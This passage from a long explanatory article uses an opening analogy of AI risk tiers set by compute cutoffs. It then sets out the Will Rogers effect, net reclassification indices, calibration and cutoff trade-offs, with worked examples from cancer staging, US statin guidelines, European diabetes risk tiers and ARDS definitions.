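A compute cutoff doesn't guarantee this, because a model can use a lot of compute and pose little risk. Suppose the system that moves up has a risk score of 1 instead of 5. The lower tier's average then rises from 2.75 to about 3.3, while the upper tier's falls from 8 to 6.25. The averages move closer together because the regulator has put a nearly harmless system in the upper tier.

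The average over all seven systems is 5 under all three cutoffs, so it is a useful check. But researchers have to calculate it from the individual systems or weight each tier's average by the tier's size. An unweighted average of the two tier averages is 5.4 under the original cutoff, 4.6 under the lower one and 6.2 under the higher one, which would look like a real change in risk.

### How new scans raised cancer survival on paper

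The effect got its name from a lung cancer study, *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985), which compared patients first treated between 1953 and 1964 with patients first treated at the same institutions in 1977. Six-month survival was higher in the later group, both overall and in each of the three main stages. This seemed to show that treatment had improved for mild and severe cases alike.

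The 1977 patients, however, had undergone many new kinds of scan, which revealed small, symptomless spread that doctors in the 1950s would have missed. Many patients who would once have been placed in a good stage were therefore placed in a bad one. They were sicker than the patients who remained in the good stage but healthier than those already in the bad one, so survival rose in both stages, just as both risk averages fell when the 5 moved up.

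Reclassification cannot explain why survival also rose in the group as a whole, because moving patients between stages doesn't change overall survival. Feinstein and colleagues pointed to a second artifact, the "zero-time shift". Doctors count survival from diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis lengthens a patient's measured survival even if the patient dies on the same day. For example, a patient might die eight months after a scan could first detect the tumor and four months after symptoms began. That patient counts as a six-month survivor only if doctors diagnosed the tumor from the early scan.

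The researchers regrouped the patients by their symptoms, which new scanners could not alter, to remove both artifacts. The earlier and later patients then had similar survival rates. This is good evidence that much of the apparent progress came from the scans, but the study compared different patients treated more than a decade apart.

A 1990 study by Pfister, Feinstein and others avoided that weakness by staging the same lung cancer patients twice, first with the old kinds of diagnostic data and then with the new data added. The new data moved 15 percent of the patients from stages I and II to stage III, according to Testa, Nahum and colleagues (1999) in *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading*.

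| Stage | Six-month survival, old data | Six-month survival, new data |
|---|---|---|
| I | 83% | 89% |
| II | 61% | 62% |
| III | 39% | 44% |

These are the same patients with the same dates of death, so the increases come entirely from relabeling. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a more detailed five-stage system, 25 percent of patients changed stage instead of 15 percent. Survival in stage II rose by five percentage points instead of one, and median survival time in stage I rose from 31.6 months to 46.9. Adding tiers for precision can also make a system's statistics less stable, because there are more boundaries for cases to cross.

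A rule that requires closer examination can produce misleading evidence that it works. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* raises this objection to a quality standard for examining lymph nodes in lung cancer surgery. When surgeons examine more nodes, they find hidden spread in more patients and move them to a higher stage. Survival then improves both in patients with affected nodes and in those without, whether or not the extra examination helped anyone. Researchers who compare survival within stages will conclude that the standard works. Moving patients between stages does not distort survival among all patients, and large recent studies of early-stage disease have not found an overall benefit, although the paper cautions that they may be biased toward finding none.

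The total can also show when the Will Rogers effect doesn't fully explain a change. In *Will Rogers revisited*, a study of 3,592 people with colorectal cancer, patients lived longer when pathologists had examined more of their lymph nodes. Reclassification would explain this pattern within stages, but the pattern also appeared in the patients as a whole, so something else must have contributed. Researchers could apply the same check to AI tiers. If incident rates fell in both tiers after a redefinition, they could check whether the rate for all the systems together had fallen too.

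### Trading misses for false alarms

The one real effect of moving a cutoff is to change who gets the duties. In the previous section's invented group of 100 systems, suppose a third cutoff, higher than both the original and the lower one, would catch five of the 10 harmful systems and raise only two false alarms.

| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harm rate above the cutoff | Harm rate below the cutoff |
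|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 50% | 98% | 71% | 5.4% |
| Original | 80% | 90% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Lower | 100% | 67% | 25% | 0% |

Lowering the cutoff raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. It also lowers the harm rate in both tiers, even though the number of harmful systems stays at 10, which is another example of the Will Rogers effect.

The three cutoffs are points on the tier variable's ROC curve. Together they divide the systems into four bands, and ranking the systems by band gives a C-statistic of 0.93 whichever cutoff the regulator adopts. The C-statistic of the two-tier label depends on the cutoff. It is 0.74 for the higher cutoff, 0.85 for the original and 0.83 for the lower. Moving from the higher cutoff to the original would therefore make the tiers better at separating harmful from harmless systems, but it would not make the tier variable a better predictor.

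Doctors have the same difficulty with lymph nodes. According to the anal cancer imaging review, they commonly treat a node as cancerous if its shorter diameter is more than 9 millimeters. But some nodes swell for other reasons, and some normal-sized nodes contain microscopic cancer. If doctors lowered the cutoff to 6 millimeters, they would miss fewer cancers but flag more healthy nodes. Raising it to 12 millimeters would do the reverse. Neither change would help them tell a cancerous node from a healthy one of the same size.

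Moving the cutoff along the same curve can still be worthwhile if the new cutoff better reflects how harmful misses are compared with false alarms. But if every cutoff on the curve produces too many misses or too many false alarms, the regulator needs a better variable or a better way to measure the current one.

Redefining a scale's categories can improve the scale even when it also produces the statistical illusion known as the Will Rogers effect. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* compared two editions of the rules for staging cancer of the esophagus. The new edition moved 11.9 percent of patients to a different stage and artificially changed the survival rates in stages I and II, but it also predicted patients' survival better than the old one.

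### When finer detection blurs the tiers

More sensitive measurement can also make tiers worse at separating high risk from low. Sekhar and colleagues studied this in anal cancer, where doctors use scans to decide whether the disease has reached the lymph nodes. The decision affects treatment much as a risk tier affects a developer's duties. Many hospitals give affected nodes about 50 to 54 gray of radiation and unaffected nodes about 31 to 36.

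The researchers combined 62 studies covering 10,569 patients and estimated that the share doctors classed as node-positive rose from 15 percent in 1980 to 37 percent in 2012. The share with large or invasive tumors barely changed over that period, so patients were probably not arriving with more advanced disease. The most likely reason for the increase was better imaging, as hospitals added MRI and then PET to older methods.

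Eleven of the studies reported survival separately for the two groups. Fitting a trend across them gave these estimates of five-year survival:

| Share of patients classed as node-positive | Node-positive survival | Node-negative survival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 70% | 23 points |
| 35% | 63% | 78% | 15 points |

Survival was higher in both groups where doctors found more affected nodes, as the Will Rogers effect predicts. But some of the increase was probably real, because overall survival, weighted by group size, was about 65 percent in the first row and 73 percent in the second. Reclassification alone would not have changed overall survival.

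The new finding was that the difference between the groups shrank as doctors classed more patients as node-positive. The researchers compared 20 studies using the hazard ratio, which here is the death rate of node-positive patients divided by that of the rest. The ratio was 2.5 where doctors classed 15 percent of patients as node-positive, but only 1.3 where they classed 40 percent that way. The Will Rogers effect can occur without the difference shrinking. In the earlier example, both averages fell by 0.75 when the system scoring 5 moved up, so the difference between them stayed the same.

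Sekhar and colleagues suspected that the newer scans were flagging healthy nodes. To test this, they simulated a million patients, with five-year survival set at 85 percent for those with truly unaffected nodes and 35 percent for those with truly affected nodes. They then simulated scans with many combinations of sensitivity and specificity, and recorded survival in the resulting groups.

In one scenario, 200 of every 1,000 patients truly had affected nodes. Scans that classed about 20 percent of patients as node-positive averaged 63.5 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity, which would mean correctly flagging 127 patients and wrongly flagging 74. Scans that classed about 35 percent as node-positive averaged slightly higher sensitivity, at 68.5 percent, but only 73.3 percent specificity, which would mean correctly flagging 137 patients and wrongly flagging 214. Most of this larger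 "node-positive" group would have healthy nodes, so its survival would look much like everyone else's. In the simulation, the survival difference between the groups fell from 25.1 points to 15.7, close to the fall in the real studies.

The result depended on how many patients truly had affected nodes. The difference shrank by 6.8 points when the true share was 25 percent and by 3.8 points when it was 30 percent. At 35 percent it hardly shrank, because the scans that flagged more patients were mostly finding real cancer. Sekhar and colleagues concluded that the true share may be lower than the 30 percent or more that modern hospitals usually report.

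This inference is plausible but indirect. The studies described their scans so poorly that the researchers had to use the calendar year as a stand-in for imaging technology. Nine of the 20 studies behind the hazard ratios did not adjust for other differences between patients. Better treatment could also have narrowed the difference if it helped node-positive patients most. The researchers considered several changes in treatment and thought them unlikely to explain much of the result, but could not rule them out.

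If the first scenario is right, the change harms patients with healthy nodes. For every 1,000 people scanned, 10 more with affected nodes would get the higher dose they need, but about 139 more with healthy nodes would get it unnecessarily. The higher dose has more early and late side effects. Sekhar and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to test whether the total harm from treatment had risen, because hospitals also kept changing the treatment.

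## How can old and new tiers be compared against outcomes?

The anal cancer studies compared different patients, scanned and treated in different years. A cleaner method is to sort the same people under both rules, as the 1990 lung cancer study did, and then count how many in each tier had the outcome. This requires knowing each person's old tier, new tier and whether the outcome occurred. A recent change in US cardiology provides an unusually complete example.

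American doctors use an equation to predict a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next 10 years. The prediction puts the patient in one of four tiers, which helps doctors decide whether to recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In 2026 the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and other societies issued a guideline that replaced the 2013 equation, which overestimated most patients' risk, with a newer one called PREVENT. The guideline also lowered all three cutoffs between the tiers.

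In *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026) applied both systems to 6,098 people in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, a long-running US study. The participants were 45 to 84 years old and had no diagnosed heart disease when they enrolled between 2000 and 2002. Over a median of 10 years, 366 (6.0 percent) had an event, meaning a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary disease. A committee checked the medical records for each event without relying on either equation.

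### Reading a reclassification table

A reclassification table has a row for each old tier and a column for each new one. Each cell below gives the number of people and, in brackets, how many of them had an event.

| Old tier | New: low | New: borderline | New: intermediate | New: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,657 (20) | 277 (8) | 58 (2) | 2 (0) | 1,994 (30) |
| Borderline | 224 (3) | 361 (10) | 146 (10) | 9 (0) | 740 (23) |
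| Intermediate | 54 (3) | 448 (20) | 1,272 (94) | 306 (32) | 2,080 (149) |
| High | 0 (0) | 4 (2) | 267 (25) | 1,013 (137) | 1,284 (164) |
| Total | 1,935 (26) | 1,090 (40) | 1,743 (131) | 1,330 (169) | 6,098 (366) |

The 4,303 people on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, stayed in the same tier. The 798 people above the diagonal moved up, and the 997 below it moved down, so 29 percent changed tier. The borderline tier grew by nearly half and the intermediate tier shrank by about a sixth, while the low and high tiers stayed about the same size.

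Each tier's observed rate is its total number of events divided by its total number of people. This rate can then be compared with the range of risk the tier is supposed to contain.

| Tier | Old range | Observed rate, old tier | New range | Observed rate, new tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 5% | 1.5% | Under 3% | 1.3% |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3.1% | 3% to 5% | 3.7% |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 7.2% | 5% to 10% | 7.5% |
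| High | 20% or more | 12.8% | 10% or more | 12.7% |

Both systems put the tiers in the right order and separate them well. They differ mainly in how well their ranges match the outcomes. Event rates were below the range in three of the four old tiers, but within the range in all four new tiers.

The individual cells contain more information than the totals. In the old intermediate tier, the event rate was 10.5 percent (32 of 306) among people the new system moved up, 7.4 percent among those who stayed, and 4.5 percent among those who moved down to borderline. The new equation therefore captured real differences in risk within a single old tier.

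The columns show that the old tiers also separate people whom the new equation groups together. Everyone in the new intermediate tier has a similar predicted risk under the new equation, but the event rate was 9.4 percent among those from the old high tier and 6.8 percent among those from the old borderline tier. The old equation was still capturing differences in risk that the new one missed. The new system therefore looks better than the old one if you read only the rows, and worse if you read only the columns. Several cells also have too few events to support any conclusion. For example, two of the four people who moved from high to borderline had an event.

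### The net reclassification index

The usual way to summarize such a table is the net reclassification index, or NRI. A good new system should move people who later have an event up and people who don't have one down. The index counts the moves in the right direction, subtracts those in the wrong direction, and does so separately for events and non-events:

event NRI = (events moved up − events moved down) ÷ all events

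non-event NRI = (non-events moved down − non-events moved up) ÷ all non-events

In the cholesterol study, 52 people with events moved up and 53 moved down. Among the 5,732 people without events, 944 moved down and 746 moved up. This gives

event NRI = (52 − 53) ÷ 366 = −0.3 percent

non-event NRI = (944 − 746) ÷ 5,732 = 3.5 percent

The new system did no better than the old one for people who went on to have a heart attack or stroke, and slightly better for everyone else. The result for the first group is imprecise because it depends on only 105 people who changed tiers, and chance alone could shift it by about five points either way.

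People without events moved down only slightly more often than people with events (16.5 percent versus 14.5 percent). Comparing these rates is more useful than counting how many of the people who moved down had no event. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues describe the downward moves as concentrated among people without events, who made up 944 of the 997 people who moved down, but they also made up 94 percent of all participants.

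Many researchers add the two parts, which here would give 3.2 percent. Pencina and his colleagues (2007) introduced the index for use alongside the C-statistic. The sum became popular in heart research and has been controversial almost ever since.

### Why critics object to adding the two parts

One problem is that the sum of the event and non-event net reclassification improvements (NRIs) can be mistaken for a percentage of patients, although the two are percentages of different groups. In *Sex Differences in Two International Guidelines for Assessing Obstructive Coronary Artery Disease*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared British and European rules for deciding which patients with chest pain need further tests. They applied both rules to 542 patients at a Beijing hospital, 146 of whom had a badly narrowed artery. Switching to the European rule moved 23 of these 146 patients up and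 six down, for an event NRI of 11.6 percent. Of the 396 others, 112 moved down and 38 moved up, for a non-event NRI of 18.7 percent.

The European rule moved a net 17 + 74 = 91 patients, or 17 percent, in the right direction. The reported total of 30.32 percent is not a percentage of patients. Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, call reading it as one a common mistake and point out that the sum can be as high as 2, or 200 percent. The mistake mattered little in the Beijing data, because both parts of the sum were positive and the European rule was better however they were combined.

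The sum is more misleading when the parts have opposite signs. *Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator*, a study of the new US equation in people with rheumatoid arthritis, reported a "modest" overall NRI of 5.27 percent. Of the 657 patients with events who changed tier, 626 moved down to low or borderline risk and 31 moved up. The share of events flagged fell from 76.0 percent with the old equation to 61.9 percent with the new one. The sum was positive only because about 5,000 people without events also moved down.

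With more than two tiers, the index also gives every move in the same direction equal weight. In the cholesterol study, 20 people with events fell from intermediate to borderline and lost their recommendation for a statin, while 25 fell from high to intermediate and kept theirs, perhaps at a lower dose. The index counts each of these people as one wrong move, as it would someone who fell from high to low. Kerr and colleagues argue that proper weights for the different moves are extremely hard to work out but that this doesn't justify making them all equal, and they prefer to examine the table itself.

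A more technical objection is that poorly calibrated models may look better than they are on the net reclassification index, as Hilden and Gerds (2013) warned in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013) demonstrated this in *Net Reclassification Index* with simulated data on 10,000 people. They fitted a prediction model to 419 of them, then added four markers unrelated to the outcome. Such markers only add noise, so a sound measure should show the expanded model doing worse on the remaining 9,581 people.

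They repeated this 100 times with different random samples. The C-statistic never improved significantly, but a two-tier NRI showed a significant improvement 82 times, and a version that counts any change in predicted risk, however small, showed one 62 times. Testing the model on new people, the standard protection against overfitting, did not prevent the error.

With two tiers, the event NRI is the change in sensitivity and the non-event NRI is the change in specificity, so their sum is the change in the Youden index. Misstating everyone's risk can have the same effect as changing the cutoff. If that brings the effective cutoff closer to the one with the highest Youden index, the NRI will be positive even though the new model ranks people no better. In *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013) attribute this problem to the NRI not being a "proper scoring rule",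 a measure on which no forecast can be expected to beat the true probabilities. They note that poor calibration can't inflate the net benefit or measures based on the ROC curve in this way.

### What its defenders reply

The index's defenders accept part of this. Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), a group that included Pencina, stated the main condition in their title, *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models*. Researchers can meet that condition by correcting a badly calibrated model before comparing it with another.

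van Giessen, Moons and colleagues (2015), in *Tailoring the Implementation of New Biomarkers*, did this in a study of about 20,000 Dutch adults. They first adjusted an old American risk score to fit Dutch death rates, then compared it with a European score at a single cutoff of 5 percent. Only 234 people changed tier. Eight people with events moved up and two moved down, for an event NRI of 5.0 percent, while the non-event NRI was close to zero. The adjustment made the comparison fairer, but it couldn't make 10 people into strong evidence. The confidence interval for the event NRI ran from −0.5 to 11.5 percent.

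The defenders also argue that adding the parts is less arbitrary than it looks. Alba and colleagues had proposed giving every patient the same weight, whether or not they had an event. Leening and Pencina (2018), in *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index*, replied that this treats a missed heart attack as no worse than one unnecessary treatment. A doctor who followed it would miss nine people who were going to have an event to spare ten people unnecessary treatment. The ordinary sum gives each event more weight because it divides events by a much smaller number than non-events. The weight is the ratio of non-events to events, which is about 16 in the cholesterol study (5,732 ÷ 366).

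Kerr and colleagues, for example, added a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries to a standard prediction model, using earlier data from the same US study. With a cutoff of 10 percent for five-year risk, the event NRI was 19.1 percent and the non-event NRI was −2.7 percent. Because people without events were much more numerous, the scan moved more people in the wrong direction than in the right one when everyone was counted equally. But with the scan, the model also flagged about 40 more people who had events and about 150 more who didn't, or roughly four extra false alarms for each extra event. A cutoff of 10 percent implies that one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, so by that standard the scan was worth adding. Kerr and colleagues used equal weighting to show how much the result depends on the weights, and they don't recommend it.

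The defenders identify the sum's hidden weight but don't show that it is right. The weight comes from how common events are, which need not reflect how harmful a miss is. If the same guideline applied to a population with half as many events, the weight on each event would roughly double, although a heart attack would be no worse. The two sides largely agree on what to do in practice. Leening and Pencina also want researchers to report the event and non-event parts separately, so that readers can apply a weight that suits the decision.

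### The comparison at the treatment cutoff

The most important boundary in the cholesterol guideline is the predicted risk above which it recommends a statin. This was 7.5 percent under the old system and is 5 percent under the new one. In both systems, it separates the borderline and intermediate tiers, so the four tiers reduce to two groups, one below the boundary and one above it.

| | Old system | New system |
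|---|---|---|
| People recommended a statin | 3,364 | 3,073 |
| With an event (true positives) | 313 | 300 |
| Without an event (false positives) | 3,051 | 2,773 |
| Sensitivity | 85.5% | 82.0% |
| Specificity | 46.8% | 51.6% |

The new system spares 278 people an apparently unnecessary statin but misses 13 more events. Whether that is a good trade depends on M, the cost of a miss, and F, the cost of a false alarm. The new system has the higher net benefit when

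278 × F > 13 × M

M ÷ F < 278 ÷ 13 = 21.4

The new system is therefore better only if one missed event counts for less than about 21 needless treatments. The guidelines' cutoffs imply how much a miss should count. A cutoff of 7.5 percent implies that a miss is (100 − 7.5) ÷ 7.5, or 12.3, times as bad as a needless treatment, and a cutoff of 5 percent implies that it is 19 times as bad. The new system is better at both ratios, but only slightly at 19. Thirteen misses then count as much as 247 needless treatments, so the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 31 needless treatments among 6,098 people.

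If a miss is less than about nine times as bad as a needless treatment, it is best to give nobody a statin. The new system is best when the ratio is between nine and 21, and the old one when it is between 21 and 51. Above about 51, it is best to give everyone a statin. Doctors who think statins are cheap and harmless might reasonably choose a high ratio, although they should judge how bad a miss is only by the harm that a statin would have prevented.

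The break-even figure of 21 is also very uncertain, because the 13 extra misses behind it are the difference between two small counts. Of the 506 people who lost their recommendation, 25 had an event, and of the 215 who gained one, 12 did. The true difference could plausibly be as small as about one event or as large as about 25, which would put the break-even ratio at about 250 or about 11, respectively. A ratio of 11 is below both ratios implied by the guidelines, so the study can't rule out that the old system was better even by the guidelines' own standards.

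The event rate was 4.9 percent in the group that lost its recommendation and 5.6 percent in the group that gained one, which helps explain why the trade is so close. At the treatment cutoff, the new system mainly exchanged one set of people for another with about the same risk.

The same method gives a clearer answer for the rheumatoid arthritis study. Its counts imply that the new equation spared roughly 4,900 people without events and missed 595 more events, or about eight people spared for each additional miss. Both guidelines' cutoffs imply that missing one event does more harm than sparing eight people does good, so the new equation did more harm than good for these patients, despite its positive NRI.

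The guideline lets doctors consider other warning signs besides the equation's result, including a calcium scan. In the new low tier, people with no calcium had an event rate of 0.9 percent, while those with a calcium score of 100 or more had a rate of 7.0 percent, close to the average for the intermediate tier. In the borderline tier, the rates were 2.4 and 8.4 percent. The low and borderline tiers therefore contain some people whose risk is well above the treatment cutoff, and a second measurement can find many of them. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues call these results exploratory because they made many comparisons.

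### Better calibration without better ranking

The new equation did not rank people by risk any better than the old one. Its C-statistic was 0.727, against 0.730 for the old one. The difference of −0.003 had a confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.015, so the data are consistent with a small decline or a small improvement.

Calibration did improve with the new equation. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues divided the number of events observed in each tier by the number predicted, so a perfectly calibrated tier would score 1. Tiers scored between 0.50 and 0.64 under the old equation, so only about half to two-thirds as many events occurred as it predicted. Under the new equation, they scored between 0.81 and 1.15. This comparison probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the new equation's developers used data from the same participants to build it.

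The two results are compatible because lowering every prediction by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged. Predictions from the new equation are generally 40 to 50 percent lower than those from the old one. The guideline lowered its cutoffs by similar proportions, from 5 to 3 percent, from 7.5 to 5 percent and from 20 to 10 percent. If every prediction and every cutoff had fallen by half, nobody would have changed tier, but the stated risks would have become much more accurate. That is roughly what happened to the 71 percent of participants who stayed in the same tier.

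More accurate risk estimates are still useful. A patient told that her risk is 20 percent may choose differently from one told 10 percent, even if both are in the high tier.

### Separating the equation from the cutoffs

The study compares the old equation and old cutoffs with the new equation and new cutoffs. Because the equation and cutoffs changed together, it doesn't directly show what each contributed. To separate their effects, researchers would also need to test the old equation with the new cutoffs and the new equation with the old ones.

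One of these, the old equation with the new cutoff, can be worked out at the treatment cutoff. The new cutoff of 5 percent was already the line between low and borderline in the old system, so everyone outside the old low tier would get a recommendation.

| | Treat at 7.5% | Treat at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Old equation | 3,364 people, 313 events | 4,104 people, 336 events |
| New equation | Not reported | 3,073 people, 300 events |

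If only the cutoff had changed, 740 more people would have received a recommendation, including 23 who had an event. Changing the equation as well removes 1,031 people from the recommended group, including 36 who had an event. The two effects mostly cancel out, leaving a net loss of 291 people and 13 events.

The table doesn't show how many people would be recommended a statin under the other combination, because 7.5 percent falls in the middle of the new intermediate tier. The number must lie between the 1,330 people in the new high tier and the 3,073 in the top two tiers, which is too wide a range to be useful. An exact count would require each participant's predicted risk, which would also show whether the new equation has the same effect at both cutoffs. If the effects differ, researchers should report both.

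Evidence from Brazil suggests that using the new equation with the old cutoffs would have cut recommendations sharply. *PREVENT vs PCE thresholds for coronary artery calcium referral* applied this combination and found that 29.3 percent of participants moved down and only 0.9 percent moved up. Almost a quarter of all participants fell below 7.5 percent. Studies like this one led to predictions that many Americans would lose statins under the new equation, but they did not test the change made in the 2026 guideline, which also lowered the cutoffs.

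Saldivar Murphy and colleagues made one comparison with the cutoffs held constant, by repeating their analysis with a basic version of the new equation. This version leaves out three measurements included in the full version: a urine test for kidney damage, a measure of long-term blood sugar and an index of neighborhood poverty. With the basic version, the share of people recommended a statin fell from 55.2 to 54.0 percent, compared with a fall to 50.4 percent with the full version. Across the four tiers, more people moved up (16.7 percent) than down (10.9 percent), the reverse of the main result, although the paper describes this as a smaller downward shift. The same guideline would therefore have a different effect at a hospital that doesn't collect those three measurements.

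Results also differ between groups in ways the overall figures don't show. Unlike the old equation, the new one does not use race as an input. The share of Black participants recommended a statin fell from 65.2 to 55.1 percent, while the share among Hispanic and Chinese participants fell by one percentage point or less. The new equation was well calibrated for Black participants, with ratios of observed to predicted events between 0.94 and 1.11. For Chinese participants, the ratio was as low as 0.21 in one tier, but only 25 Chinese participants had an event. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, which used deaths from cardiovascular disease as the outcome, reports an overall NRI of 0.093, with an improvement of 0.212 in men and none in women.

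### How statins affect the outcomes

All these comparisons assume that people would have had the same events whatever tier they were in. Statins make this doubtful, because they prevent some of the events the equations are meant to predict. At the start of the study, 16 percent of participants were already taking a statin, and many more began during the next 10 years. A person who took a statin and stayed healthy counts as a non-event, and so as someone treated needlessly, even if the drug prevented a heart attack.

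Treatment can make an accurate equation appear to overestimate risk. Suppose 100 people each have a 10 percent risk without treatment, half of them take a statin, and the statin prevents a quarter of the events they would otherwise have. We would then expect 5 + 3.75 = 8.75 events instead of 10, which makes the ratio of observed to predicted events about 0.88. The old equation's ratios were much lower. Even if everyone had taken the statin, the ratio would have been 0.75, so a statin of this strength could explain only part of the old equation's error.

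Saldivar Murphy and colleagues got similar results when they excluded people who took statins at the start, but that doesn't account for people who began later. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, a large US study, looked separately at patients who had not taken statins. In that group, the new equation underestimated risk, while the old one was close to the observed rate except among the patients at highest risk. This is nearly the opposite of the calibration result in the cholesterol study. People who don't take statins may differ in other ways from those who do, so the result doesn't prove that the old equation was right. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one, and an equation can match the events in a partly treated population while getting that risk wrong.

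The problem is most serious near the treatment cutoff. The 506 people who lost their recommendation had an observed event rate of 4.9 percent, just under the new cutoff of 5 percent. If statins prevented even one event in that group, its rate without treatment would have been above the cutoff.

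## What happened when other fields redrew their tiers?

The cholesterol study in the previous section checked outcomes for everyone, which is unusual. Doctors, prison officials and bank regulators have redrawn tiers using incomplete evidence, and four of their revisions show how much can be learned from it.

### European heart-risk tiers for people with diabetes

The European Society of Cardiology puts people with type 2 diabetes into three tiers according to their risk of dying from diseased arteries within 10 years. The risk is supposed to be under 5 percent in the moderate tier, 5 to 10 percent in the high tier and above 10 percent in the very high tier. Doctors assign patients to tiers using a list of conditions instead of calculating a percentage for each patient, and the society recommended that list without first validating it.

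The 2019 rules put patients in the very high tier if they had had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, had severe damage to an organ such as the kidneys or eyes, or had at least three further risk factors, such as smoking or high blood pressure. The 2021 rules removed the risk-factor criterion and changed the definition of organ damage.

Orsi, Solini and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of all-cause mortality according to the European Society of Cardiology risk*, applied both sets of rules to an Italian cohort of 15,773 people with type 2 diabetes. Diabetes clinics recruited the patients between 2006 and 2008, and the researchers checked who was still alive in October 2015. Their tables classify 15,656 of the patients.

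| Tier | Patients, 2019 rules | Died | Patients, 2021 rules | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 60 (0.4%) | 5.0% | 126 (0.8%) | 5.6% |
| High | 5,612 (35.8%) | 12.7% | 10,427 (66.6%) | 15.7% |
| Very high | 9,984 (63.8%) | 28.9% | 5,103 (32.6%) | 38.3% |
| All patients | 15,656 | 23.0% | 15,656 | 23.0% |

Mortality rose in all three tiers although the same 3,602 people died, which is the Will Rogers effect again. Most patients who changed tiers had at least three risk factors and went from very high to high. The new definition of organ damage also moved 475 patients with sight-threatening eye disease out of the top tier and 124 with both protein in the urine and reduced kidney function into it.

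The 2021 tiers predicted death somewhat better. Calculated from the counts in the table, ignoring when each death occurred, the C-statistic was 0.61 for the 2019 tiers and 0.64 for the 2021 tiers. The new very high tier had a higher death rate than the old one, but because it was half the size, it included only 54 percent of the patients who died, compared with 80 percent for the old tier.

The new, smaller tier contains 933 fewer people who died and 3,948 fewer who survived than the old one, so it has the higher net benefit only if missing one death is less than about 4.2 times as bad as treating one survivor as very high risk. The guideline's 10 percent boundary implies that missing a death is nine times as bad, which would favor the old tier. However, that boundary refers to deaths from arterial disease, and Orsi and colleagues had no information on causes of death. If arterial disease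 caused fewer than about half of the 933 deaths, the same ratio would favor the new tier.

Death rates within the old top tier support moving the risk-factor group down. Patients placed there only for their risk factors died at a rate of 28.7 per 1,000 patients per year. The rate was 45.5 for those with organ damage but no earlier heart attack, stroke or similar event, and 56.3 for those who had had one. The old high tier had a rate of 16.1, so the risk-factor group was closer to that tier than to the rest of its own. After the move, though, the high tier combines patients with quite different death rates.

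The new top tier also combines patients with very different death rates. The rate was 42.2 among patients with earlier cardiovascular disease alone, 58.8 among those with organ damage alone, and 100.6 among those with both. A fourth tier for patients with both would have separated the patients better than either set of rules did.

Age explains much of the difference between tiers. Under the 2019 rules, the average patient was 41 in the moderate tier, 63 in the high tier and 69 in the very high tier. When Orsi and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the higher tiers no longer differed from the moderate tier by a statistically significant amount. After the same adjustment, the 2021 very high tier still had about twice the death rate of the high tier, so the newer rules capture differences in patients' health that age doesn't explain.

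Orsi and colleagues suspect that both sets of rules overestimate risk, partly because they put almost nobody in the moderate tier. This evidence is weak because the patients came from specialist hospital clinics, where few people with mild diabetes would be expected, and because a tier for deaths from arterial disease cannot be calibrated against deaths from all causes. The researchers also lacked data on thickening of the heart muscle, which counted as organ damage in 2019, and on nerve damage, which counted in 2021, so their versions of the two rules are close approximations.

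### The Berlin definition of acute lung failure

In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), fluid leaks into the lungs and the blood gets too little oxygen. Doctors grade it mainly by the oxygen ratio, which is the pressure of oxygen in the patient's arteries divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air they breathe. A lower ratio means the lungs are working less well.

A 1994 conference of American and European specialists set two cutoffs on this scale. Patients with a ratio of 300 or less had "acute lung injury", and those at 200 or less had ARDS. In 2012 an international task force replaced these categories with the Berlin definition, which has three tiers: mild (above 200 and up to 300), moderate (above 100 and up to 200) and severe (100 or less). Patients with a ratio between 200 and 300 now counted as having ARDS, and the old ARDS tier split in two. The review *Update in acute respiratory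 distress syndrome* notes that the task force also required a minimum level of the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths, because the ratio partly depends on the ventilator's settings.

The task force checked its tiers against deaths in about 4,200 patients from earlier studies. Mortality was 27 percent in the mild tier, 32 percent in the moderate tier and 45 percent in the severe tier. The C-statistic for predicting death was 0.577, compared with 0.536 for the 1994 definition. The difference was statistically significant, but both figures are only a little better than chance (0.5). The task force also considered adding four measurements, including lung stiffness, to the definition of severe ARDS, but dropped them because they did not improve the prediction of death.

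A later paper, *Predictors of survival in critically ill patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome*, describes the Berlin definition as only slightly better than the old one at predicting death, and notes that its designers did not intend it for prognosis. Doctors also use the tiers to choose treatments and select patients for trials, and a definition can help with both even if it predicts survival poorly.

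*Is there still a role for the lung injury score* describes an independent group of 550 patients whose data show where the small improvement comes from.

| Tier | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 76 | 14 (18%) |
| Moderate | 257 | 48 (19%) |
| Severe | 217 | 73 (34%) |

The three tiers have a C-statistic of 0.60 in these patients. Using only the new cutoff of 100 would also give 0.60, while using only the 1994 cutoff of 200, which separates mild cases from the rest, would give 0.52. The new cutoff therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the boundary between mild and moderate adds almost nothing to the prediction of death. However, with only 76 mild cases, a modest real difference between those two tiers could have gone unnoticed.

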